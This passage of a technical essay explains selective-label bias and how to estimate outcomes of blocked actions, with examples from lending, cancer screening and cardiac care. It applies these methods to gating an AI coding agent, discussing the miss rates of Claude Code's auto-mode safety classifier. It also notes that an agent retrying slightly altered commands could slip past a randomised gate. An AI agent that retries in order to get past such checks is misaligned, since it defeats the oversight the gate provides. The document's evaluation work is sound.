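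Kozodoi and colleagues report a much larger gap at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 borrowers it accepted in the usual way, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 18,047 applicants Monedo rejected had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been 58%. The random sample probably differed in some other way, such as when people applied.

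In medicine the problem is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer and doctors then biopsy some of them.

| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
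| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other nine-tenths have cancer at the same rate, there are about 50 cancers among people with normal scans and 67 among people with abnormal ones, and the sensitivity is 57%. This correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose to biopsy people with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, the 5 in 40 rate found in those biopsies is too high for the rest. The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases, because finding one cancer in those 40 biopsies instead of five would raise it to 87%.

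Prostate cancer screening comes close to using a fixed threshold, because doctors have usually recommended a biopsy only when PSA, a blood protein, exceeds 4 nanograms per millilitre. In one study of 6,691 men, only 705 had biopsies. The researchers concluded that the test missed 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men, and that earlier estimates were too favourable because doctors rarely check men with healthy readings (PBS, 2003). Cronin and Vickers warn that these corrected estimates rest on very few cases. They calculate that one more missed cancer among the younger men with the lowest readings would have cut the test's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.78. Ian Thompson and other researchers got more direct evidence by taking biopsies from 2,950 men with readings below 4. They found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2% (California Healthline, *Common Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Test Does Not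 Detect Some Tumors, Study Finds*).

### How selection can reverse a ranking

Selection can reverse a model's ranking of cases, which matters because an analyst can often repair miscalibrated scores if they rank cases well. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) shows this in a study of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that doctors confirm by passing a catheter into the arteries. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who had this procedure, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass. Among patients who had the procedure, the models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770.

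They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither a catheter procedure nor a stress test. These patients had no diagnosis to compare with the predictions, so the researchers used deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days instead. The AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with lower risk scores tended to have more of these events.

The change of outcome might explain part of the drop, but probably not the reversal. Models trained on types of heart attack that often show on an ECG had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.709 for the same outcome in the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

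Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by what doctors know and the model does not. A patient with a clean ECG usually has the catheter procedure only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Clean ECGs among tested patients therefore often come with disease. In their simulation, a worrying sign of this kind appears in 90% of patients with disease that the ECG cannot show and in 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Without it, they test 5% of those with the cleanest ECGs and 90% of those with the most abnormal ones. Disease that does show on the ECG affects 5% of the remaining patients at the clean end and 35% at the abnormal end. If 30% of all patients have the hidden disease, Bayes' rule gives these rates of disease of either type:

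| ECG | All patients | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest | 33.5% | 73.5% | 13.0% |
| Most abnormal | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

A model that learned the tested column perfectly would rank the clean ECG as more dangerous. That ranking is wrong for untested patients and for patients overall, and more data from tested patients would only make the model more confident in it. In the simulations, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent the reversal, but weights that also used the hidden sign restored a useful ranking.

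The same could happen to a program that computes confidence from the text of a proposed change. Suppose reviewers approve the deletion of a database table only when they know a colleague has rehearsed it. Deletions in the log will then succeed more often than routine edits, and the program will learn to give deletions high scores, including the unrehearsed ones that reviewers block.

### Published figures for Claude Code

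In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language-model classifier replaces the user's approval and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that the classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions, about 9 of 52. The 52 were actions that an employee had denied or that were flagged afterwards.

The 17% is therefore an estimate of the miss rate for dangerous actions that someone noticed. With 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned part of the classifier on this set, so the estimate may be somewhat too low. The miss rate for dangerous actions that nobody noticed could be higher or lower. With another 52 of those, the overall miss rate would be 34% if the classifier missed half of them and 9% if it caught them all.

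A company also can't work out from the miss rate alone how many dangerous actions will run, because that depends on how many the agent proposes. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, but doesn't say how many calls were dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier would let through about 2 dangerous calls in every 10,000 if 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, and 17 if 1 in 100 is.

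Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids selective labels. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, so the correct label was known whatever the tester decided. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%. These rates are for planted commands in a test environment, where the testers had no project of their own at risk. But if people deny real dangerous actions about as rarely, they approve more than six for each one they block, and a set of cases built partly from denials may represent only a small part of the danger.

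Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Blocking 3% of actions can shift a recorded success rate by at most 3 percentage points, but it can still keep most of the rare destructive actions out of the record. Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 proposed actions and deny the other 300. If 10 of the approved actions destroy something important and 15 of the denied ones would have, the log includes only 10 of the 25 destructive actions proposed.

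The August article also compares harm in real use. The comparison covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a production-level harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic's broader conclusion that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions requires the flagging to work similarly in both modes.

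A lower percentage of harmful sessions among those flagged might not mean that auto mode has fewer harmful sessions. If the pipeline also flags sessions in which the classifier stopped a dangerous attempt, many flagged auto mode sessions will contain no harm. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags 100 under manual approval and 300 under auto mode. About 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions are then harmful, even though the percentage is lower for auto mode. Auto mode has more harmful flagged sessions once the pipeline flags its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

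Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Manual sessions may therefore contain more of the work that could cause production-level harm. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives each one more chances to go wrong. To compare harm per session, Anthropic would need the number of sessions flagged in each mode, a graded sample of the unflagged ones, and a way to match the work people do in the two modes.

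## Estimating blocked outcomes by assumption

If nobody can run the 300 blocked changes, checking whether 0.8 was right requires an assumption about how many would have succeeded. Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible answers, eventually to a single one, but they are harder to defend and that answer may be wrong.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski worked out how much an analyst can learn while assuming nothing about the missing cases. If all 300 blocked changes would have failed, the agent's success rate is 630 in 1,000. If all would have succeeded, it is 930 in 1,000. So

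0.63 ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ 0.93

The gap between these bounds equals the share of changes blocked. Logging more changes under the same gate makes the estimate of each bound more precise but does not narrow the gap.

The agent could therefore be overconfident by as much as 17 points, underconfident by as much as 13, or exactly right. Its Brier score is 0.64 − 0.6r, where r is the success rate, so it lies between 0.082 and 0.262. The bounds on r would show whether the agent was overconfident or underconfident only if its confidence fell outside them. For example, an agent that gave 0.95 to all 1,000 changes would have been overconfident by at least 2 points.

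When a gate blocks most cases, the bounds are very wide. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender, covering 53,367 loans, 8,644 defaults and 337,277 rejected applications. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted, but the rate if every applicant had received a loan could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) followed 2,391 patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped. Of these, 26% woke and left hospital alive, and 60% died without it being clear whether they could have recovered, mostly after doctors withdrew life support. The share who could have recovered is therefore between 26% and 86%, a range Elmer and colleagues consider too broad to be useful.

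The bounds are tighter for an operator who only wants to compare gates. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes entirely from cases that the old gate blocked and the new one would let through. If a new gate would run the same 700 changes plus 50 of the blocked ones, between 630 and 680 of the 750 would succeed, or 84% to 91%. If it would run only changes that the reviewers also let through, the log already contains every outcome needed.

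### Reviewers of differing strictness

Suppose that two reviewers handled the 1,000 changes, and that the company assigned 500 to each at random.

| Reviewer | Assigned | Approved | Succeeded | Failed | Bounds on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 279 | 21 | 0.558–0.958 |
| B | 500 | 400 | 351 | 49 | 0.702–0.902 |

Because the changes were assigned at random, both sets have the same success rate, apart from chance, so bounds from either reviewer apply to all 1,000. B blocked fewer changes, and using B's record alone narrows the range from 0.63–0.93 to 0.702–0.902.

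The best lower and upper bounds can come from different reviewers, so the most lenient reviewer may not supply both. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the analyst uses one decision-maker's successes for the lower bound and another's failures for the upper bound. In the table, B has more successes and more failures than A, so A's record adds nothing without a further assumption. If A had instead approved 390 changes and 370 had succeeded, A's record would raise the lower bound to 0.74, while B's 49 failures would still set the upper bound at 0.902.

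*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assigned reviewer as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which cases get labels but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. This requires that reviewers differ in strictness, that they are assigned at random, at least among cases with the same recorded features, and that they affect the outcome only by approving or blocking a change. The bounds no longer hold if the company sends its riskiest migrations to B, or if B corrects code before approving it.

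*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in strictness to compare a program with human decision-makers, a method called contraction. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new classifier would be a better gate than A. The analyst starts with the 400 changes that B approved, because they all have labels, and uses the classifier to rank them by risk. Removing the riskiest 100 leaves 300, the number A approved out of 500. If 35 of B's 49 failures were among the 100 removed, 14 remain, compared with 21 for A, so the classifier would be the better gate at that level of strictness.

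Contraction can't simulate a gate more lenient than the most lenient reviewer. It can simulate one that approves 60% or 70% of changes, but not 90%, because nobody knows how the 100 changes B blocked would have turned out. It also assumes that the classifier would block those same 100. It compares gates rather than checking a probability, so it can't show whether a probability of 0.8 was right.

An analyst can learn more from A's record by assuming that B would approve everything A would. B's 400 approvals then consist of 300 changes that A would also approve and 100 that A would block. The first 300 should include about 279 successes, as A's approvals did, which leaves 351 − 279 = 72 of B's successes among the other 100. The estimated success rate for those 100 is therefore 72%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 88% given 500 changes per reviewer.

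If the changes that B blocked were no better than these, at most 72 of the 100 would have succeeded, and the overall success rate is at most (351 + 72) / 500, or about 0.85. The confidence of 0.8 would be right if 49 of the 100 would have succeeded. In the version of the example where the true rate is 0.75, only 24 would have.

The weak point is the assumption that B approves every change A approves. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) argues that such assumptions are particularly unlikely to hold when decision-makers are randomly assigned. Reviewers differ in knowledge as well as strictness. A might be a database specialist who approves migrations that B would block. The 72 is then the number of successes among changes only B would approve minus the number among changes only A would approve, and 72% need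 not be the success rate of either group.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which two reviewers reveal the success rate of all changes exactly. The formula is

(0.702 − 0.558) / (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.72

This is the same 72%, but it now describes all 1,000 changes instead of the extra 100. The estimate assumes that, among changes with the same recorded features, the size of the gap between the reviewers' approval rates is unrelated to the chance of success. Reviewers usually agree about obviously good or bad changes and differ over doubtful ones, so the doubtful ones would need to have an average success rate. In the example, only 9 of the 100 changes that B blocked could have succeeded. Chen and colleagues call their own conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail.

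### Limiting how much blocked cases differ

A company with one reviewer, or with reviewers who choose their own cases, can still do better than the worst case if it is willing to limit how different the blocked changes are. Rambachan and colleagues define

δ(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

which is the success rate of blocked cases minus that of cases that ran, among cases with recorded features x. The analyst sets a lowest and a highest value for δ, and the bounds follow. With no features other than the confidence of 0.8, the success rate of all changes is 0.9 + 0.3δ.

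| Assumed success rate of blocked changes | δ | Success rate of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% (worst case) | −0.9 to 0.1 | 0.63–0.93 |
| 30–90% | −0.6 to 0 | 0.72–0.90 |
| 60–90% | −0.3 to 0 | 0.81–0.90 |
| 90% (missing at random) | 0 | 0.90 |

Under the third assumption the agent was underconfident, but under the second it might have been overconfident. The conclusion changes at δ = −1/3, where 170 of the 300 blocked changes, or 57%, would have succeeded. Rambachan and colleagues call this point the breakdown level. They calculate one for a credit score at a large Australian bank. The score seems more accurate for applicants with higher incomes if one ignores the missing outcomes of unfunded applications. The breakdown level is how much funded and unfunded applications would have to differ for that difference in accuracy to disappear.

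Engineers may well be able to say whether the share of blocked changes that would have worked was above or below the breakdown level of 57%, even though few could say what that share was.

Nothing in the log supports any particular limit, and the bound also depends on how the limit is expressed. Rambachan and colleagues often set limits as a multiple of the observed rate. If blocked changes fail at most three times as often as the ones that ran, at least 70% of them would succeed and the lower bound is 0.84. If they succeed at least a third as often, the lower bound is 0.72. Both limits could be described as "a factor of three", so an analyst should translate any such limit back into a number of changes before asking anyone to believe it.

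Other data can help justify a limit. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use a proxy that exists for every case, such as whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. They assume that the proxy matches the true outcome as often for blocked cases as for the others. Suppose an automated check of the code matches the outcome for 90% of the changes that ran, and passes 40% of the blocked ones. Then between 30% and 50% of the blocked changes would have succeeded. This puts the overall rate between 0.72 and 0.78, so 0.8 was too high. But if reviewers blocked changes because they knew about problems that the check misses, the check will match the outcome less often for those changes, and the bounds will be wrong.

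An analyst can also set different limits for different kinds of change, or for each band of a reliability table. In a band where the gate blocked everything, the bounds are still 0 and 1.

### Reject inference

Lenders usually want a single number for each rejected applicant. They call the methods for producing one "reject inference", which Hand and Henley reviewed in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). The alternative is to treat the accepted applicants as if they were all the applicants, which Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova call the "known good-bad" approach in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021).

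Extrapolation fits a model to accepted applicants and applies it to rejected ones. In the running example, it gives the blocked changes the 90% success rate of those that ran, so the overall rate is also 90%. This only repeats the rate among the changes that ran, even though the calculation appears to account for the blocked ones.

Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, without inventing labels for the rejected. All 700 changes look alike in the log, so each counts as 1,000/700 of a change and the estimate is again 0.90. Extrapolation and reweighting both assume that labels are missing at random, so they could recover the true rate of 0.75 only if the log recorded which services were mid-migration.

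Parcelling drops that assumption. The analyst sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk, decides how much riskier they are than accepted applicants in the same band, and assigns labels at random to match. If the blocked changes fail three times as often as the others, the overall success rate is 0.84. If they fail six times as often, it is 0.75. Kozodoi and colleagues note that parcelling works if the analyst chooses the right adjustment. Unlike a full sensitivity analysis, it gives the result for only one adjustment, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice.

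All of these methods also need the recorded features to mean the same thing for accepted and rejected cases, but often the meanings differ. In the LendingClub data, the amount on an issued loan may be lower than the applicant requested, while a rejected application shows the full request. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank and finds two errors in how the data was originally prepared, including a variable whose categories differed between the accepted and rejected files. An agent's log could have the same problem if it keeps the full code of changes that ran but only a summary of the blocked ones.

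Testing reject inference requires outcomes for applicants whom a lender would normally turn away. Kozodoi and colleagues had such outcomes from the 1,967 loans that Monedo, the small-loan company in Spain, approved at random. They trained models on the ordinary records, using several methods to handle rejected applicants, and tested the models on the random loans. The last column is the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom each model ranks as safest.

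| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Brier score | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaults | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cutoff on predicted risk | 0.803 | 0.183 | 24.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

The standard methods barely improve on ignoring rejected applicants, and counting them all as defaults makes the scoring model considerably worse. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method does better by leaving out the rejected applicants who look least and most like accepted ones, and labelling the rest only where a simple model is confident. Even so, they conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve a scoring model.

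The gains also depend on how much the gate blocks. Kozodoi and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Crook and Banasik that reweighting helps more when a lender accepts fewer applicants. In Kozodoi and colleagues' own simulation, where 30% of applicants were good, their method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20%. An operator whose reviewers block 30% of changes can therefore expect smaller gains. Reject inference may also do harm. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that the model finds, collapses.

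Monedo approved loans automatically, so its records probably included most of the factors behind its decisions. Human reviewers may use much more information than the log records. When Kozodoi and colleagues simulated staff who overrode the model because of a hidden feature, their method was best until overrides affected more than about 20% of applications, after which a model of the kind James Heckman introduced in 1979 did better. Heckman's kind of model estimates the decision and the outcome together and allows hidden factors to affect both, but it depends on assumptions about how those factors are distributed. On the Monedo data it did no better than reweighting.

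Kozodoi and colleagues report much larger gains for evaluating a score than for training one. They draw a random label for each rejected applicant, using the probability of default from an earlier scoring model, then compute the Brier score or AUROC for all applicants and average over many draws. On the Monedo data, this estimated the true Brier score with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.031 when they ignored rejected applicants and 0.035 with reweighting.

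Copying this for an agent would be risky, because the obvious source of probabilities is the agent itself. If an analyst uses the agent's own 0.8 to draw labels for the 300 blocked changes, about 240 will count as successes, and the overall success rate will come to 0.87. The agent will then look calibrated on the blocked changes regardless of what would have happened to them, so the probabilities have to come from another source.

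### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can also estimate blocked outcomes. Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to judge the 1,431 cardiac arrest patients whose life support was stopped before anyone could observe whether they would recover. Three or four specialists reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and other tests, and each separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued. This took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 43 minutes per patient.

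In 36% of cases, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%. In 16%, every expert put it at 1% or more, and in the other 48% they disagreed about whether it reached 1%. They agreed much more about whether the chance was substantial. In 86% of cases, every estimate was below 10%. The estimates therefore suggest that the true recovery rate is nearer to 26% than to 86%.

Elmer and colleagues showed the experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the experts' typical answer did not change. The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing this, and the lowest estimate for any of them was between 25% and 50%. So the experts could recognise patients who would do well, but there was no matching test for patients who looked hopeless, where an error would matter most.

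Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to train and check prediction models in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Their data, from the same hospital, include 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with only expert estimates. The table shows three versions of one neural network. The second and third also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes.

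| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Some weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUROCs are nearly identical, although the first model's predictions for patients without known outcomes differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average. A hospital that checked only how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would not notice this gap. But the third model is not the best either, because it comes close to the experts partly by giving almost everyone a low chance of recovery. Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so a constant forecast of 68% would have a Brier score of 0.218, better than the second and third models. Shen and colleagues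 stress that the expert estimates are not true outcomes, so a model that agrees with them is not necessarily accurate.

Collecting new estimates is expensive, so another approach infers expert opinion from past decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes this for cases that experts almost never let through, where there is no overlap. A model first predicts the experts' decisions. If it gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of going ahead, the analyst uses the experts' implied prediction as the label. The paper tests this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. It made little difference to measured performance, probably because the model could confidently predict few of the staff's decisions to turn calls away.

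In most companies only one reviewer sees each change, so nobody can count how often reviewers agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) estimates agreement indirectly, by measuring how much each expert's past decisions influence a model that predicts decisions. The method infers agreement when a confident prediction depends on the decisions of many experts, but not when it depends on those of only one or two. The final model learns from experts' decisions where they seem to agree and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. On child welfare hotline data, it became better at identifying a kind of high-risk case that staff recognised but that the recorded outcome, removal of the child from home, did not fully capture.

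The method assumes that when experts agree, they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement could also come from shared mistakes or biases, and that the data alone can't show which. Suppose each of three engineers wrongly predicts failure for 20% of changes that would work. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.8% of those changes. If all three rely on the same outdated guide, that share could be 20%.

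Agreement among experts is better evidence when they have seen how similar cases turned out, which the cardiac specialists mostly hadn't. If doctors withdraw life support whenever a certain sign appears, every patient with that sign dies, and the deaths seem to confirm that patients with the sign can't recover. Reviewers who always block a certain kind of change have the same problem, because they never see one succeed.

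Where reviewers disagree, the company can check their judgement. If B approves everything A would, A would have blocked 100 of the changes that B approved, and 72 of those succeeded. Treating A's refusals as failures would therefore have mislabelled most of these changes. The company can't run this check on the 100 changes that B blocked and A presumably would have blocked too, but a method based on agreement would trust the reviewers on those changes.

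Reviewers can also agree to block a change without believing it will fail. During a holiday freeze, they may block everything, including changes they expect to work. Even without a freeze, if a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, a reviewer should block a change with an 85% chance of success. A company that wants to know what its reviewers expect should ask them for a probability, as Elmer and colleagues did, instead of counting each block as a predicted failure.

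Suppose the company asks three engineers about each of the 300 blocked changes. They all agree that 80 would have succeeded and 160 would have failed, but disagree about the other 60. If the company trusts the unanimous answers and treats the other 60 as unknown, the agent's success rate is between 0.71 and 0.77, so 0.8 was too high. But if a quarter of the 160 expected failures would have succeeded, the upper bound rises to 0.81, and 0.8 could have been right.

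## Running a random sample of blocked actions

A company can learn how blocked changes would have turned out by running a random sample of them. Suppose a program runs each blocked change anyway with a probability of one in ten. The reviewer may have known about a migration that nobody logged, but the random selection doesn't depend on it. The blocked changes that run therefore differ from the rest only by chance, even in ways the log doesn't record. Random selection ensures that labels are missing at random among blocked changes, which most methods of reject inference have to assume.

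The random draw of blocked actions to run has to come after the reviewer's decision, and the log must record the probability used. If a reviewer instead picks "a few borderline ones to try", the reviewer's judgment again determines which outcomes are observed.

### The inverse-propensity estimate

If a change had a 0.1 chance of running and ran, it counts as ten changes. With D again 1 for an action that ran and 0 otherwise, Y its label and e its propensity, the estimated success rate of all n proposed actions is

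(1/n) × Σ DᵢYᵢ / eᵢ

This is the inverse-propensity estimate, which Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, credit to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). To see that it is unbiased, take a single action whose result would be Y(1) if it ran. It runs with probability e and adds Y(1)/e to the sum, or it stays blocked and adds nothing. Its expected contribution is

e × Y(1)/e + (1 − e) × 0 = Y(1)

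The average over all actions is therefore correct in expectation, without any model of why changes fail or what reviewers know. This requires e to be above zero for every action (the overlap condition) and the logged value of e to be correct.

In the running example, the 700 changes that reviewers approved have a propensity of 1, and 630 of them succeeded. The company picks 30 of the 300 blocked changes at random and runs them, so each blocked change has a propensity of 0.1. Of those 30, 12 succeed. The estimated number of successes across all 1,000 changes is 630 + 12/0.1 = 750, so the estimated success rate is 0.75. The standard error is 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 0.027, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. Running 60 blocked changes, with 24 successes, would narrow the interval to about 0.71 to 0.79.

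The same weights correct other measures, such as the Brier score. The 18 failures among the exceptions count as 180, so the score is (750 × 0.04 + 250 × 0.64) / 1,000 = 0.19, compared with 0.10 on the changes that reviewers approved.

Whether 30 exceptions are enough depends on the decision. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, changes should skip review only if more than 90% of them succeed. The worst-case bounds of 0.63 to 0.93 could not rule out a success rate above 90% for this agent, but 30 exceptions do. Sixty exceptions would be enough to settle whether 0.8 was too high, but 30 are not quite enough, because 0.8 is at the very edge of their interval.

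### What the exceptions cost

The 30 exceptions cause 18 failures that the reviewers would have prevented. If each failure loses nine times as much as a success gains, the test loses 18 × 9 − 12 = 150 units. The 700 approved changes only break even at that ratio (630 − 70 × 9 = 0), so the company loses 150 units overall. The second 30 exceptions would lose another 150 units and narrow the interval by about one and a half percentage points on each side.

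Running fewer exceptions saves money, but the estimate quickly becomes less precise. In the table, each of the 300 blocked changes gets a separate random draw, so the number that run also varies. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise than it would be if exactly 30 or 60 were picked.

| Chance of running | Expected runs | Expected failures | Weight of each run | 95% range around 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
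| 0.5 | 150 | 90 | 2 | ±0.02 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 36 | 5 | ±0.04 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 18 | 10 | ±0.06 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.8 | 100 | ±0.21 |

Each blocked change that would succeed adds (1 − e)/e to the variance of the estimated total, where e is the propensity, the probability that the change is run. This is 9 when e is 0.1 and 99 when e is 0.01. In the last row, one more or one fewer success moves the estimated rate by 10 points. That range is wider than the worst-case bounds, which can be calculated without running any blocked changes.

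*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how the payments company Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments that its fraud model would block. In the talk's simplest example, the model blocks payments with a risk score above 50, except for a random 5% that Stripe lets through. If 4,000 of 5,000 付payments let through this way turn out to be fraudulent, then about 80,000 of all the payments scoring above 50 are fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments score 50 or below, the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89% of all fraud.

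Letting through a flat 5% of blocked payments spends much of the budget on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe instead lowers the chance of letting a payment through as its fraud score rises, perhaps to 1 in 10,000 at the top of the scale. This saves money, but a single payment let through at that rate counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates. Stripe computed its estimates over a rolling 90 days, and they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

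Manapat also warns that payments are not independent, because a fraudster whose card fails will try again. He recommends making one draw for the whole checkout session. An agent may also retry with a slightly different command when the gate blocks its first one. With a separate 10% draw each time, an agent that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one attempt through. The company should draw once per task or group of related attempts, and treat each task or group as one observation when it calculates the interval.

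Once the log exists, the company can use it to test new gates or thresholds without running new exceptions for each one.

### The doubly robust estimate

A company usually has some idea which blocked changes would have worked, and it can use this to make the estimate more precise. Let m(X) be a predicted probability of success given the recorded features. The doubly robust estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / eᵢ ]

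The first term predicts the result of every action. The second measures how far the predictions were off for the actions that ran, and scales up the error. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero, so a wrong propensity adds no bias. The second term also removes any bias in the predictions if the propensities are right.

Suppose the company predicts that blocked changes succeed at the same 0.9 rate as approved ones. It then expects 270 successes among the 300 blocked changes and 27 among the 30 exceptions. Only 12 of the exceptions succeed, 15 fewer than predicted. Because the exceptions are a tenth of the blocked changes, the estimated shortfall across all 300 is 150. The corrected figure is 270 − 150 = 120 successes, and the overall estimate is again 0.75.

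If a bug makes the log record a propensity of 0.2 when the real one was 0.1, the inverse-propensity estimate falls to 0.69. A doubly robust estimate with a correct prediction of 0.4 stays at 0.75, because the exceptions did as well as predicted. With the same logging error and a prediction of 0.9, the correction is only half as large as it should be, and the estimate is 0.825. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the prediction error and the propensity error, which is one minus the ratio of true to logged propensity. Here both errors are 0.5, so the estimated success rate of blocked changes is 0.25 too high.

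A company that sets the propensities should know them, so the main benefit of adding predictions is precision. With separate draws at 0.1, predicting 0.4 for each blocked change narrows the range from ±0.06 to ±0.05. A bad prediction, such as 0.9, causes no bias but widens the range to ±0.07, which is worse than using no prediction. Dudík and colleagues found similar gains in precision on nine public datasets after hiding most of the labels at random. Both weighted estimates were unbiased, the doubly robust one had less error, and using predictions alone gave much more bias.

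The method is much less reliable without randomisation. Kozodoi and colleagues adapted it to Monedo's ordinary records of small loans in Spain and had to estimate the propensities. Its typical error in estimating a model's Brier score was 0.051, compared with 0.031 for ignoring rejected applicants. They attribute the larger error to the difficulty of prediction with so many features and to the changes needed to apply the method to lending.

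### Lenders that approved loans at random

Monedo's 1,967 random loans allowed Kozodoi and colleagues to find out which corrections worked, but about 1,300 of the loans went bad.

A lender that approves applicants at random can limit its losses by keeping the loans small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian digital lender that automatically approved 4% of new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020, regardless of their credit scores. The lender also randomised the maximum first loan, from about $2.75 to $35.75. Because the 4% were a random sample of all new applicants, their repayment rate estimates the rate for all new applicants without weighting.

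*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a more cautious experiment at a South African lender, with first-time applicants for four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers approved 1,405 applicants as usual and divided the other 1,492 into 787 marginal cases and 705 "egregious" ones, such as suspected frauds. A program then randomly selected marginal cases for officers to approve, with probability 0.5 for those with better credit scores and 0.25 for the rest. The egregious cases had no chance of selection, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

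The extra loans appeared profitable, though less so than the usual ones, which suggests that the lender had been too strict. Over the following 6 to 12 months, applicants whom the program marked for approval had higher incomes and less hunger on average, but they reported more stress and depression. Exceptions can also help or harm people outside the company running the test.

Officers followed only 53% of the instructions to approve, because their pay depended partly on repayment. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the program had selected with everyone it had not, whether or not they received a loan. An operator who looked only at the loans made would again have a sample that officers had chosen.

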